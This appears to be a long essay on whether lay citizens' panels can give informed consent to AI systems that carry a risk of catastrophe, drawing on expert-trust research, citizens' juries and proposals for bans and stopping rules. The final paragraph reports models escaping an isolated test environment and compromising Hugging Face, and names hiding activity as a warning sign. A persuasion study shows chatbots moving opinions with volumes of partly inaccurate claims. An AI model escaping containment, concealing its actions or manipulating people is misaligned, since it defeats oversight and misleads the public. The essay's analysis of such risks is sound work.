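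In a study by Kahan and colleagues, 88% of participants with egalitarian and communitarian values accepted a scientist as a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert when he said that climate change was a serious risk, compared with 23% of those who favoured hierarchy and individualism. The second group became much more likely to regard him as an expert when he played down the risk. Kahan and colleagues call this cultural cognition, meaning that people form beliefs about risk that fit their values. It suggests that people who seem to ignore the scientific consensus may sincerely believe that most real experts agree with them.

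Americans had been arguing about those three subjects for years, and each side knew what its allies thought. It is less clear whether AI catastrophe divides people in the same way, because people who distrust big companies and people who distrust rapid social change can both find reasons to fear it. In van der Bles and colleagues' experiment on migration statistics, people hostile to immigration trusted the figures less, but stating the uncertainty affected them no differently from anyone else. A panel member's values may therefore influence whom she believes, while she can still understand a range.

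### Showing people claims about AI catastrophe

*Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in total. Participants read news headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, about its present harms or about its benefits. Reading about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. Participants were much more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they read.

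That result casts some doubt on a strong version of premise 4. Headlines about extinction raised one kind of concern without changing which danger people thought most important. However, a few headlines are a weak treatment compared with several days of testimony, and participants did not have to reconcile conflicting probabilities from two experts. The experiment shows that messages about extinction can change how people feel, but it does not show how much they would affect a decision about whether to approve an AI system.

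### How a novice could choose

People can have rational ways to deal with disagreement even if they respond to it badly. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice could justifiably believe one of two experts who contradict each other. The novice cannot check their technical claims, so Goldman considered evidence she could check: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with them, appraisals of their competence (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

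A novice who cannot follow an argument may still notice that one expert keeps answering objections while the other changes the subject. Goldman thought this could indirectly show who knows more, though a quick, smooth reply may reflect only debating skill. On AI, a panel member could ask a sceptic why a system with a goal would let people switch it off, and ask a worried expert why engineers could not design one that would. But both usually have an answer, as the two sides in *Roots of Disagreement* did. It is more useful to ask whether each expert can explain the view they reject, which many of Field's respondents probably could not have done.

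Goldman warned that the number of experts who agree proves little by itself. Suppose a novice thinks a sceptic and a worried expert are equally likely to be right. A disciple who would repeat the worried expert's view whether or not it was true gives her no reason to change her mind. Agreement from a researcher who would side with the worried expert 80% of the time if that expert were right, and 40% if he were wrong, should raise her confidence in the expert to about 67%. Since AI researchers mostly read the same papers, each additional opinion is worth less than it seems. Their estimates also vary so widely that counting opinions would not show a clear winner.

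People can also misjudge how widely an opinion is held. Weaver and colleagues (2007), in *Inferring the Popularity of an Opinion From Its Familiarity*, found that hearing one person repeat an opinion three times made it seem almost as widespread as hearing it from three people. Repetition could thus mislead a novice trying to follow Goldman's advice.

A novice who judges experts by their credentials must first decide which kind of expertise the question requires, and the experts dispute that too. Hinton and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing, but Hinton puts the risk at 10% and LeCun puts it near zero. Their credentials show that both know how neural networks work, but not that either can predict how a society will manage machines more capable than people. Superforecasters have credentials in prediction but usually none in AI.

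**Interests.** Goldman thought a novice could sometimes see that an expert was biased or had a reason to lie. AI companies profit if the public thinks their systems are safe, so a warning from someone like Amodei seems to go against his own interests. But a company may also attract investors by describing its product as powerful enough to be dangerous, or welcome rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Organisations that study extinction depend on donors who take it seriously, and they compete for attention with researchers who study present harms. A novice therefore has reason to discount almost everyone a little, but seldom has a clear reason to prefer one side.

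Goldman found track records the most promising test of which expert to trust, because a novice can check a prediction once its date arrives. She may not understand how an astronomer predicts an eclipse, but she can look at the sky on the day. Nobody can check a forecast of extinction this way, but a sceptic's record on how fast AI advances matters if his low estimate depends on slow progress. That record is weaker evidence about whether people could control the systems once they existed, and few experts have made enough dated predictions for anyone to compare their records.

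A careful novice could use Goldman's tests to reject some experts, such as one who cannot state the opposing argument or whose predictions keep failing. The tests would rarely help her choose between estimates of 1% and 25%. This limit applies to anyone outside the field, and it supports premise 4's claim about competence more strongly than the experiments do.

The experiments give less support to the claim that people simply absorb what they hear. Given the same information, smokers and non-smokers reached different views, as did Kahan and colleagues' hierarchical individualists and egalitarians. What people hear still matters, especially when they know little, and the wording of a risk can change their trust in its source even when the facts stay the same. But no experiment described here varied how often people heard each of two conflicting experts. Based on what researchers have measured,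 an organiser who wanted to steer a panel might have more influence by choosing a witness who sounds certain than by recalling a hesitant one five times.

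## Whether a lay panel would adopt the expert view it hears most

The experiments in the previous section mostly tested people who read a few sentences on their own. A panel has more time and can question the experts, so it might judge a dispute better. But its members depend on the organisers for almost everything they hear. According to premise 4, that dependence is decisive, and a panel adopts whichever view the organisers present most often.

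### How organisers can steer a panel

The views a lay panel hears depend on which experts are invited and which of them agree to come. Roberts, Lightbody and colleagues (2020), in *Experts and evidence in deliberation*, studied three citizens' juries, small panels that question witnesses and then deliberate. The juries considered wind farms in three Scottish towns in 2013 and 2014. Each had 15 to 18 members and heard five witnesses: two in favour of wind farms, two against and one neutral. A supervisory board decided whom to invite. The organisers had to approach 25 people to find seven witnesses, one of whom sat on the board and none of whom were women. Although the sides were balanced in number, the jurors heard only from people who would give up a Saturday without pay. Roberts and colleagues suspect that people with strong opinions are more willing to do this, which would help to explain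 why neutral witnesses are so hard to find.

In a comparison of energy and environment projects, five was both the smallest and the most common number of witnesses. That is very few for a subject on which experts disagree as much as they do about AI. If an organiser drew five researchers at random from the latest AI Impacts survey, the panel would have a 24% chance of hearing no one from the most worried quarter, and the same chance of hearing no one from the least worried quarter. It would have a 44% chance of missing at least one of the two groups, compared with 6% if it heard twelve witnesses. An organiser who calls only five could therefore easily give a panel a lopsided picture without meaning to.

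Jurors can choose the witnesses. Two South Australian juries on the nuclear fuel cycle did so in 2016, picking from lists of 85 and 200 names. But people who are new to a subject may not know whom they need to hear, or may pick witnesses who agree with them.

Organisers also decide how long each witness speaks and in what order. At a British citizens' summit on climate change in 2007, a government speaker had twenty minutes, while speakers for business, trade unions, consumers and academia had five minutes each. Nobody argued the opposing case. At the Scottish juries, the neutral witness spoke first and explained the background. Jurors found this helpful, but they and the other witnesses doubted his neutrality, and one complaint was that there was "nobody to cross-examine him". The first speaker at a panel on AI would probably explain what the estimates of catastrophe mean. That speaker could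 begin with the superforecasters' 0.38% or the researchers' 10%, and the panel would compare every later figure with that one.

Whoever writes the briefing has similar power. The Scottish organisers compiled a handbook, which jurors took home between the jury's two days. On the second day, after the witnesses had gone, two of the organisers stayed as "information officers". They answered questions using the handbook and the witnesses' presentations, and occasionally challenged a consensus that they thought the jurors had reached too easily. Roberts and colleagues report that this deepened the discussion, but they also recognise that it gave two people a lot of influence. Whoever writes a briefing on AI would also choose the rule for pooling the experts' estimates, and that choice alone could reverse the verdict.

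Facilitators and voting rules affect what a panel decides after it has heard the evidence. Between October 2019 and June 2020, the French government asked the 150 members of the Citizens' Convention for Climate, chosen by lot, how France could cut its greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030, in a spirit of social justice. *“Co-construction” in deliberative democracy* (Giraudet, Apouey and colleagues, 2022), which draws on the work of thirty social scientists who watched the sessions, reports that the facilitators preferred consensus to interim votes and that members learned the voting rules only a few hours before the final session's votes. Members voted on 44 blocks of up to thirteen measures each, so anyone who wanted to reject one measure had to reject its whole block. They passed 43 of the blocks, all but one with at least 85% support. Giraudet and colleagues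 believe that voting by block helped to produce these majorities. A company that asked a panel to approve a new AI system, its safeguards and its promised medical benefits in a single vote would gain the same advantage.

A panel can also shift in one direction even if the organisers don't steer it. People who already lean the same way tend to move further in that direction when they talk to one another, which psychologists call group polarisation. The French organisers balanced their panel by age, sex, education and region but not by views on climate, and its members were more concerned about the environment than the general public. An invitation that mentioned human extinction would probably attract worried people, as the Harvard event did, and they might become more worried by talking to one another, whatever the witnesses said.

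### Telling learning from capture

Suppose that 60% of a panel's members would approve an AI system on the first morning, but only 20% would after three days of hearings. The members may have learned that the system was more dangerous than they thought. Or the organisers may have swayed them by choosing frightening witnesses or giving those witnesses more time. Either way, members would change their votes, feel better informed and give reasons they had heard from the witnesses. Testing their knowledge would do little to show which had happened, because a member could score full marks on true facts that one side had selected.

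To distinguish the two explanations, researchers would have to vary the testimony at random. They could convene many panels, give them all the same witnesses and arguments, and toss a coin to decide which expert speaks a second time. The second speech must contain nothing new, because new evidence ought to change people's minds. If panels that heard the worried expert twice refused the system more often than the other panels, repetition would have swayed them. The researchers could also give some panels a sound argument and others a version with a serious flaw. Panels that were learning from the arguments would be less persuaded by the flawed version.

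These experiments are expensive because panel members influence one another, so their opinions are not independent. If twenty panels of fifteen people all reach unanimous verdicts, researchers have twenty observations rather than three hundred. If a second speech raised a panel's chance of refusing from 50% to 80%, researchers would need nearly eighty panels, or about 1,200 people, to detect the effect by the usual statistical standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detection). The French convention alone cost €6.7 million, though a two-day jury is much cheaper.

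Roberts and colleagues cite a 2018 review that found little experimentation with how citizens' juries hear evidence. They were surprised that researchers had paid so little attention to witnesses, since earlier work suggests that information influences jurors' opinions more than any other part of the process. We therefore know what some panels decided, and sometimes that the hearings changed members' minds, but seldom whether different witnesses would have led to a different verdict.

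### Panels that judged disputed risks

In 1976, scientists in Cambridge, Massachusetts, publicly disagreed over recombinant DNA research, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Some feared that altered microbes would escape the laboratory and spread disease. The city manager, James Sullivan, appointed a review board of residents to advise the City Council. He excluded supporters and opponents of the research because he expected them to try to sway the neutral members.

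At the time, Cramer reported nine appointments to the board in *Sullivan Names Nine Residents To Sit On DNA Review Panel*, whereas Cambridge Day counts seven. The members included a nun who worked as a nurse, a physician and a clerk at a typewriter ribbon company, and none had experience of biological research. They met twice a week for four months. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*, they heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours. In January 1977 they unanimously told the council that the research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than those of the National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency. The council ratified their recommendations, as Dalton reported in *City Council Approves DNA Research*.

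Of the panels described here, this one is closest to the AI case, because experts disagreed about a possible disaster with no track record, and the people who would suffer from it had not chosen the research. Cambridge Day's account also shows how hard it is to tell whether a panel has learned from experts or been captured by them. It reports that the scientists in favour of the research had the more polished argument and that the existing data supported them. The board learned if the data persuaded it, but if the polish did, the other side might have won with better speakers.

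There is some evidence that the board learned. George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research, said that its members had done "a very important and highly successful job" of educating themselves, according to The Harvard Crimson. Matthew Meselson, a biochemist who supported the research, was also impressed. Wald's praise is better evidence, because his side lost and he had reason to complain that the hearings were unfair. The board also added restrictions of its own, so it did not simply adopt the view of the scientists who won. It could do this because laboratories came in four levels of containment, so members could accept the research and still act on the critics' fears. A panel that can only approve or refuse an AI system could not compromise in this way.

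Doctors have used similar panels to study cancer screening, on which experts have disagreed for decades. Screening finds some cancers early enough to save lives, but it also causes false alarms and leads to treatment for cancers that would never have caused harm. In New Zealand, Paul, Nicholls and colleagues (2008), in *Making policy decisions about population screening for breast cancer*, asked eleven women aged 40 to 49, picked at random from the electoral roll, whether the government should offer free mammograms to all women in that age group. The women spent a day and a half hearing expert witnesses with opposing views and deliberating. All but one changed their minds and voted against the screening.

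Group polarisation doesn't explain this result, since it would have made a group that began in favour of screening even keener. The women objected that the test was inaccurate and could do harm, and that there was no firm evidence that it saved lives at their age. These were sensible reasons, and Paul and colleagues concluded that people's support for screening may change when they have accurate information and time to deliberate. But a jury swayed by the more persuasive witness would also have given the reasons it heard from that witness. With only eleven members, a few confident women could have persuaded the rest.

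*Deliberative democracy and cancer screening consent* (Thomas, Glasziou and colleagues, 2014) reports an Australian experiment on the PSA test, a blood test for prostate cancer. The researchers randomly assigned men to a two-day community jury or a control group. Afterwards, jury members were 0.6 standard deviations less inclined to have the test. If intentions follow a bell curve, the average jury member was less keen than about 73% of the control group. The result was on the border of statistical significance (p = 0.05), but the difference was still there three months later. Jury members also gave the test's accuracy correctly and considered themselves much better informed.

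Because men were assigned to attend at random, the jury probably caused the difference between the groups, rather than the kind of man who volunteers for one. We can't say the same about the Cambridge board or the New Zealand women. But Thomas and colleagues varied only whether men heard the testimony and did not vary its content. Men who heard different experts might have come away keener on the test.

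Rychetnik, Doust and colleagues report in *A community jury on PSA screening* that the same jury also advised the government. The men agreed unanimously about what the government should do, and recommended that it help general practitioners give patients better and more consistent information. Yet about half of them said they would still consider having the test themselves. Men who had simply absorbed the experts' opinion of the test would not have differed so much about their own plans. The result also shows that a panel can agree unanimously on policy while its members differ about what they would consent to for themselves.

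*Involving a Citizens’ Jury in Decisions on Individual Screening for Prostate Cancer* (Mosconi, Colombo and colleagues, 2016) describes a jury of fifteen citizens in Italy who received a booklet and had a two-day meeting with experts. Twelve decided that the national health service should discourage men aged 55 to 69 from having the PSA test. Most public health agencies already advised against the test, and Mosconi and colleagues regarded its continued use as a significant problem. The jury may well have been right, but because the organisers and most experts held the same opinion, its verdict does little to show whether the jurors learned from the evidence or followed the experts.

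### When panels go against the experts

Some lay panels have overruled their experts. In 2014, Degeling, Rychetnik and colleagues held three juries in Sydney, described in *What should happen before asymptomatic men decide* (2015). The forty participants had varied backgrounds and no experience of prostate cancer. The researchers asked them what general practitioners owe to men who might have a PSA test. The Sax Institute, an Australian research organisation, reports that the jurors wanted doctors to raise the subject with men over 50 and explain the possible benefits and harms, despite contrary advice from the doctors' professional college. The UK Supreme Court reached a similar position in *Montgomery* when it stopped letting the profession decide what patients should hear.

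The Scottish juries also resisted more than their witnesses expected. Four of the seven witnesses doubted how much the jurors could learn, and one didn't think they had taken in anything. Several witnesses therefore held the low opinion of lay panels stated in premise 4. But several also said they had not been prepared for such a demanding and adversarial experience. The jurors mostly asked about facts, and they referred to the witnesses' evidence when they deliberated. Roberts and colleagues also cite the political scientist James Fishkin, who found that people feel freer to examine an issue for themselves once they learn that the experts disagree, whereas the surgeons in the English cancer teams had feared that disagreement would only confuse patients.

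The French convention produced evidence on both sides. Its governance committee, whose co-chairs the prime minister had chosen, divided the members into five groups: housing, transport, food, consumption, and production and work. These topics left out most questions about how France should generate its energy, including the role of nuclear power. The committee did not always explain how it chose the experts, and it ignored some of the members' requests for particular speakers. Invited experts usually took turns to speak and had no chance to challenge one another's evidence. Some of the convention's own advisers pushed for measures they liked or dismissed others, and the facilitators did not always stop them. At the end of the convention, 65 members answered a question about their sources, and 92% of them named the outside experts among the most important.

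Even so, the members defied the experts and organisers several times. The government had created the convention after the Yellow Vest protests, which were prompted partly by a planned carbon tax increase, and many observers expected it to settle the tax's future. During the second session, while economists were discussing the tax's pros and cons, a few members interrupted angrily and said they were not there to make up for the government's failures. Nobody raised the subject again. Members also voted not to put their technical proposals to a referendum, although leading figures on the governance committee had encouraged it. They voted to lower the motorway speed limit, which most of the experts had not suggested. Giraudet and colleagues conclude that the experts and organisers heavily framed the debate but left the members in control of what they proposed.

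The carbon tax dispute suggests another kind of capture. At the first session, 72 of the 136 members who answered a survey supported a higher tax. At the last, 57% of those voting supported a five-year moratorium before any discussion of an increase, and 28% opposed it. The members had not adopted the economists' framing, but a few angry people may have done what premise 4 expects organisers to do, so it is hard to call the result independent judgment. The survey and the vote were on different questions, and fewer people took part in the vote, so we can't be sure how many members changed their minds.

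Members resisted the experts most on subjects they knew from daily life, such as fuel prices and driving. Their proposals on the far more technical subjects of building and European farm policy strongly reflected the experts' views. AI catastrophe is much more like farm policy, because few people have any experience they could use to judge a witness's account. It is also easier for a panel to remove a topic from the agenda than to notice that one is missing. The French members could object to the carbon tax because the committee had put it on their agenda. Members of an AI panel who had heard no estimates of the danger of refusing a system might never think to ask for them.

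These cases rule out the strongest version of premise 4, that a panel will adopt whatever it hears most. Panels have overruled professional bodies and rewritten their agendas, and members who heard the same witnesses have disagreed about what they would do themselves. A weaker version remains plausible, in which organisers have a good deal of influence over a panel on a technical subject, mostly through what they leave out. In none of these cases did expert estimates differ as widely as they do for AI, and the screening juries could at least ask what past trials had found.

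### Asking an AI to explain the disagreement

Panel members who struggle to follow the experts may ask an AI chatbot for help, especially in the evenings between hearings. They would then be hearing from a source that the organisers had not chosen and the opposing witnesses could not question. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested how persuasive such a source can be, using four experiments with 6,923 participants. Several of the team work at the UK government's AI Security Institute.

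In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100. They then exchanged text messages for about fourteen minutes with an AI system or a person who was trying to persuade them, and rated the statement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters voted on which policies to argue for, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In a second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned after studying the AI system that had beaten them. A third experiment tested professional canvassers. The table shows how much each kind of persuader changed participants' ratings, compared with a neutral, non-political chat.

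| Persuader | Average shift towards the persuader's side, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament for the public | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to the debaters' speed and message length | About 9.7 |
| AI without limits | About 14 |

The AI systems were more persuasive because they said more. They answered in less than a second with about 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers restricted the AI systems to short, slow messages, the systems did no better than the coached debaters. The AI systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation when unrestricted and about 12 when restricted, and persuaders who made more claims changed more minds. The total number of claims predicted success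 better than the number of accurate ones. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether participants thought their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05).

Hackenburg and colleagues provide better evidence for premise 4 than the experiments on repetition do. They varied how much the same kind of persuader could say, and people moved further towards the persuader's view when it said more. But the participants heard only one side, and nobody disputed its claims. The AI systems also made many different claims rather than repeating one. A panel that heard equally long, fast cases for and against approval might end up with its original view, or might just be exhausted.

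When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. This is reassuring for people who have time to return to their earlier opinions about policy. It matters less for a panel, which would probably vote within days of its last conversation with a chatbot, and whose approval of a dangerous system might be irreversible.

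These results may exaggerate the danger, because a chatbot that a panel member asks for a balanced explanation is not trying to win her vote. Hackenburg and colleagues think that AI could leave people better informed, though only some of the models they tested were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were much less accurate. They also point out that the companies that build the most persuasive systems can decide which positions those systems will argue for. This is especially worrying when the subject is the risk of AI catastrophe, because the company that built the chatbot may be the one asking the panel for approval, or a rival that hopes to get approval next.

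Asking several companies' chatbots would do little to help a panel member avoid this bias, because language models tend to give similar estimates of the risk and learned from much of the same text. If three chatbots gave the same estimate, that would be little more evidence than asking one chatbot three times.

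## Procedures meant to make a panel's consent better informed

Organisers could address some of a lay panel's weaknesses by running it differently, but they cannot change the state of the science. One proposal is therefore to wait until the experts agree before asking the public for permission.

### Waiting until the experts agree

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published a Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, defined as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in". The institute's press release, Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*,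 lists Hinton, Russell and the political strategist Steve Bannon among the first signatories. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* later reported more than 50,000 signatories.

The first condition is a response to premise 2. If nearly all experts agreed that the risk was tiny, a company could give a panel one credible figure, and the members would not have to choose between witnesses. But the experts, rather than the public, would then have decided the hardest question, whether the technology was safe, and the panel would have little left to judge except the technology's benefits and lesser harms.

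The second condition is weaker than consent. A signatory writing for RUSI, a British defence think tank, restates it as "widespread public consent", but people can support a project without understanding its risks. The institute's own poll found that 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, but the poll doesn't establish what they understand about the risks.

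The statement does not specify who would judge whether a consensus exists, and the answer could depend on the rule they used. Suppose a government relied on the latest AI Impacts survey. If consensus meant that at least half of researchers put the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 10% or lower, it would already exist, because the median answer was 10%. If it meant that 90% of them put the risk at 1% or lower, only about a quarter would agree, and any group larger than a tenth of the field could prevent a consensus by holding out. A proper test would need a new question, since the survey's questions were about AI in general and not about a superintelligence that somebody claims to control.

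*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a treaty to implement a ban. An executive council, initially just the United States and China, would govern it. They suggest lifting the restrictions once alignment researchers have a years-long record of solving problems and there is an established consensus that their methods would work on superintelligence. They leave the exact conditions open, and their list does not include public approval. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose president thinks extinction is the most likely outcome, so a sceptic might reasonably ask for other people to help write the conditions.

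One side could therefore block development for decades without acting in bad faith. Scher and colleagues expect the halt might last that long, and accept that humanity would forgo useful AI in the meantime. Supporters of a ban can reply that nobody should have to bear a risk of extinction while a quarter of researchers put it at 25% or more. But a ban is also imposed on people, since a dying patient who would accept Aaronson's 2% risk for a chance of a cure has no more say over it than Häggström's objectors had over GPT-5.

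The policy analyst Dean Ball raised another difficulty, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. Ball said he would have stayed silent if the statement's signatories had demanded a permanent ban, but he could not see how existing research could continue under a ban that lasts until someone proves the technology safe. Researchers can hardly agree that a system is safe without studying something like it. Mowshowitz, who signed the statement, answered that nobody can prove a superintelligence safe and that developers can only reduce the risk to an acceptable level. That condition is easier to meet, but someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable, which was the question for the panel.

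No government has adopted the procedure. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced bills in the US Congress that would ban superintelligence permanently, whatever scientists came to believe. Less powerful but still advanced systems would need federal approval, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Development of those systems would pause until a new department had staff and safety rules. A regulator of this kind avoids indefinite blocking by making the decision itself while experts still disagree. Neither bill has become law, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

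### Briefing the panel on the disagreement itself

If organisers do not want to wait, they can try to explain the disagreement. This answers premise 3, that being told the range of estimates is not being told the probability. Panel members cannot learn why the experts differ from a range of 0.1% to 30%, but they could from a better briefing.

A sceptic and a worried expert would write the panel's briefing together. Each would state the other's case and revise it until the other accepted it as fair. They would then list the facts they agree on and the claims they dispute, and each would name observations that would change their mind and say by how much. Psychologists call this an adversarial collaboration, and Daniel Kahneman promoted it as an alternative to the usual exchange of hostile papers.

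Suppose the two experts agree that it matters whether AI systems try to evade shutdown in a particular safety test, which will take place next year. They give the panel these invented figures for the risk of catastrophe if it approves the system:

| | Sceptic | Worried expert |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that systems evade shutdown in the test | 10% | 50% |
| Risk of catastrophe if they do | 5.5% | 36% |
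| Risk of catastrophe if they do not | 0.5% | 4% |
| Overall risk | 1% | 20% |

The overall figures follow from the others. The sceptic's, for example, is 0.1 × 5.5% + 0.9 × 0.5% = 1%. A panel that accepts at most a 5% risk and sees only the bottom row has to decide which expert to believe. The other rows show that both experts put the risk above 5% if the systems fail the test and below 5% if they pass. If the panel waits a year for the test result, it can decide without choosing between the experts.

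Real disagreements about AI rarely divide this neatly. The Forecasting Research Institute came closest to this procedure in its 2023 paired study of sceptics and worried specialists. Even the best questions in that study would barely have narrowed the gap between the two groups. The institute was trying to understand the experts and did not test whether such a briefing helps a lay panel.

The institute's participants understood one another's arguments and still disagreed, which suggests an objection. If specialists can study the structure of a dispute for weeks without settling it, panel members with a few days are unlikely to do better, so premise 4's doubt about their competence remains. The best reply is that panel members don't have to settle the dispute, just as Freedman did not expect patients to resolve their doctors' disagreement before joining a trial.

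A joint briefing also makes it harder for either side to control how the other's view is presented. It gives the panel a version of Goldman's test, because the panel can see whether each expert is able to state the opposing view to its holder's satisfaction. But giving two authors equal space may make a fringe opinion look as common as a mainstream one, so the briefing should also include the number of experts who hold each view. The two authors can also agree to leave something out, or forget to discuss the risks of refusing the technology if both care mostly about the technology itself. And some experts belong to neither camp, such as Narayanan and Kapoor, who could not fill in the table honestly because they deny that anyone can estimate the probabilities in it.

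### Running many panels at once

Someone has to speak first, however careful the briefing is. Organisers can find out how much the order of speakers matters by convening many panels and randomising the order. This tests premise 4 on the same hearings that produce the verdict.

Suppose a government convenes twenty panels of fifteen people, and all of them hear the same witnesses and read the same briefing. Ten panels, chosen at random, hear the sceptics first, and the other ten hear the concerned experts first. Eight of the panels that hear the sceptics first approve the AI system, compared with three of those that hear the concerned experts first.

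If the order of speakers really makes this much difference, swapping the witnesses would reverse the verdict of at least half of all panels. Nobody can tell which ones, since each panel hears the evidence in only one order. A government that convened a single panel would get a clear answer and never learn that it depended on who spoke when. It would be hard to call an approval obtained this way the members' informed judgment of the risk.

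Twenty panels are too few to show that the order of speakers caused the gap. If the same eleven panels would have approved in either order, randomly assigning the twenty panels to two groups of ten would still produce a split at least as uneven as eight to three, in either direction, about 7% of the time. Even if the effect is real, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from a few percentage points to more than seventy.

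The government would learn even less from finding no gap. If hearing the sceptics first raised a panel's chance of approving from 50% to 80%, an experiment with twenty panels would detect the effect at the 5% significance level only about 13% of the time. A company could run a small experiment, find no gap and claim that its hearings had no framing effects.

Counting verdicts can also exaggerate how many people changed their minds. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026), which proposes that citizens' assemblies give collective consent to uses of data, notes that assemblies often pass on only the recommendations that more than 75% of members support. For a panel of fifteen, that means at least twelve votes. Suppose each member votes independently, with an 85% chance of approving when the sceptics speak first and a 70% chance when the concerned experts do. The panels would then approve about 82%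 and 30% of the time. Changing the order would shift about two votes per panel on average, but it would change the approval rate by more than fifty points. Real members influence one another, so the actual figures would differ, but organisers should publish the individual votes as well as the verdicts.

The most serious objection is that the experiment can reveal a problem without solving it. It does not show why the order mattered or, because no order is neutral, which ten panels judged better. Members might have compared everything with the first figure they heard, or the sceptics might have been better at opening a hearing than at closing one. And if all twenty panels heard the same unbalanced list of witnesses, they could agree and still be misled.

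The government could meet part of this objection by announcing in advance that it would accept an approval only if most panels in each order approved. The system in the example would fail, since only three panels approved in one of the orders. The rule would also reject a refusal that depended on the order. If the two orders gave different results, there would be no verdict, and the organisers could change the format, perhaps by letting the two sides alternate, and try again with new panels. They should also announce every panel before it meets, or a company could convene twenty and publish only the eight whose verdicts it preferred.

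Researchers have carried out parts of this procedure on other topics. *Equality of Participation Online Versus Face to Face* (2015) describes a project that randomly assigned people to read on their own or to join one of four kinds of discussion, ranging from a single two-hour session to two and a half days of meetings. Everyone received the same background material, so the project varied the format but not the information provided. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) describes a virtual citizens' assembly in Britain in 2023, in which groups of four or five people discussed the same nine questions in three one-hour sessions. The assembly shows that researchers can run many small groups in parallel cheaply, but its members heard no expert witnesses. Randomising the testimony that panels hear about AI still seems to be only a proposal.

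### Making consent conditional and revocable

Medical researchers deal with volunteers' ignorance of the risk differently, by letting them change their minds as the evidence arrives. This practice is a reply to premise 1. A volunteer who does not know the probability of harm when she joins a trial can still protect herself if someone is watching for harm and she is free to leave.

Large trials often have a data monitoring board, a committee independent of the investigators that examines the results while the trial is running. Before the trial begins, the researchers set stopping rules for how much evidence of harm or benefit would end it early. In 2002 the board for a Women's Health Initiative trial of hormone therapy found that breast cancer cases had crossed the limit. The investigators stopped the treatment after an average of about five years instead of the planned eight and a half. If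 new findings matter but do not justify ending the trial, researchers have to report them and may ask volunteers to consent again.

The Dutch philosopher Ibo van de Poel adapts these protections for technology in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2015). He calls a technology experimental if people have too little experience of using it to know its benefits and risks, and argues that introducing such a technology is an experiment on society. He does not think informed consent can justify these experiments. Like Hansson, he objects that it would give each person a veto over risks that everyone shares, and adds that the information a rational person would need may not exist.

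Van de Poel also considers a proposal similar to a lay panel, from Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger's textbook on engineering ethics. They suggested that a group could consent by proxy for people with similar interests and a similar exposure to risk. Van de Poel thinks that requiring the group to be unanimous may be too strict, but he doubts that a majority's agreement would still be informed consent. It might instead be justified as respect for people's autonomy.

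In place of informed consent, van de Poel proposes sixteen conditions based on the Nuremberg Code, the Declaration of Helsinki and the Common Rule. Several correspond to the protections in trials. Someone must monitor the technology and be able and willing to adapt or stop it. Its developers must first use every other reasonable way to learn about the risks, such as laboratory tests, and then introduce it gradually, so that mistakes stay small and people can learn from them. They must also keep society from becoming so dependent on the technology that it cannot give it up.

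The conditions on autonomy are closer to consent. The people affected must be informed and able to influence the experiment, and democratically legitimate bodies must approve it. Because a majority could use such a body to sacrifice a minority, van de Poel adds that people must be able to withdraw, that risks and benefits must be shared fairly, and that harm must be reversible or, if it is not, compensated. He treats all sixteen conditions as obligations that stronger reasons can override, not as a checklist.

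A risk of extinction removes most of this protection. Nobody can withdraw from it individually, no vulnerable group can stay outside the experiment, and nobody would be left to compensate. A democratic body could still approve the risk, but without the safeguards meant to make majority rule acceptable. Van de Poel did not design his conditions for such a case. He prefers gradual learning to imagining disasters, and warns that unlikely scenarios, such as tiny robots consuming the planet, distract people from more important problems.

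Withdrawal protects people only against harm that arrives gradually. Suppose an AI system would do harm at a steady rate for ten years, but monitors notice and shut it down after six months. Revoking consent would then prevent 95% of the harm. If the same harm arrived in a single day, revoking consent would prevent none of it. The hormone trial's stopping rule worked because breast cancer appeared in a few women at a time, over years. The TGN1412 volunteers could leave their trial at any time, but they had no reason to until the drug was already in their blood.

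A panel could tie its stopping rule to warning signs instead of to the harm, since such signs can appear before any catastrophe. It could approve a system on condition that permission ends if the system escapes confinement, hides what it is doing or helps to build its successor without supervision. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* lists several warning signs from 2026, including OpenAI's disclosure that models it was testing had broken out of an isolated environment and compromised the AI platform Hugging Face. A duty to report significant new findings would have required the company to tell a panel that had approved those tests, and the panel could then have reconsidered.

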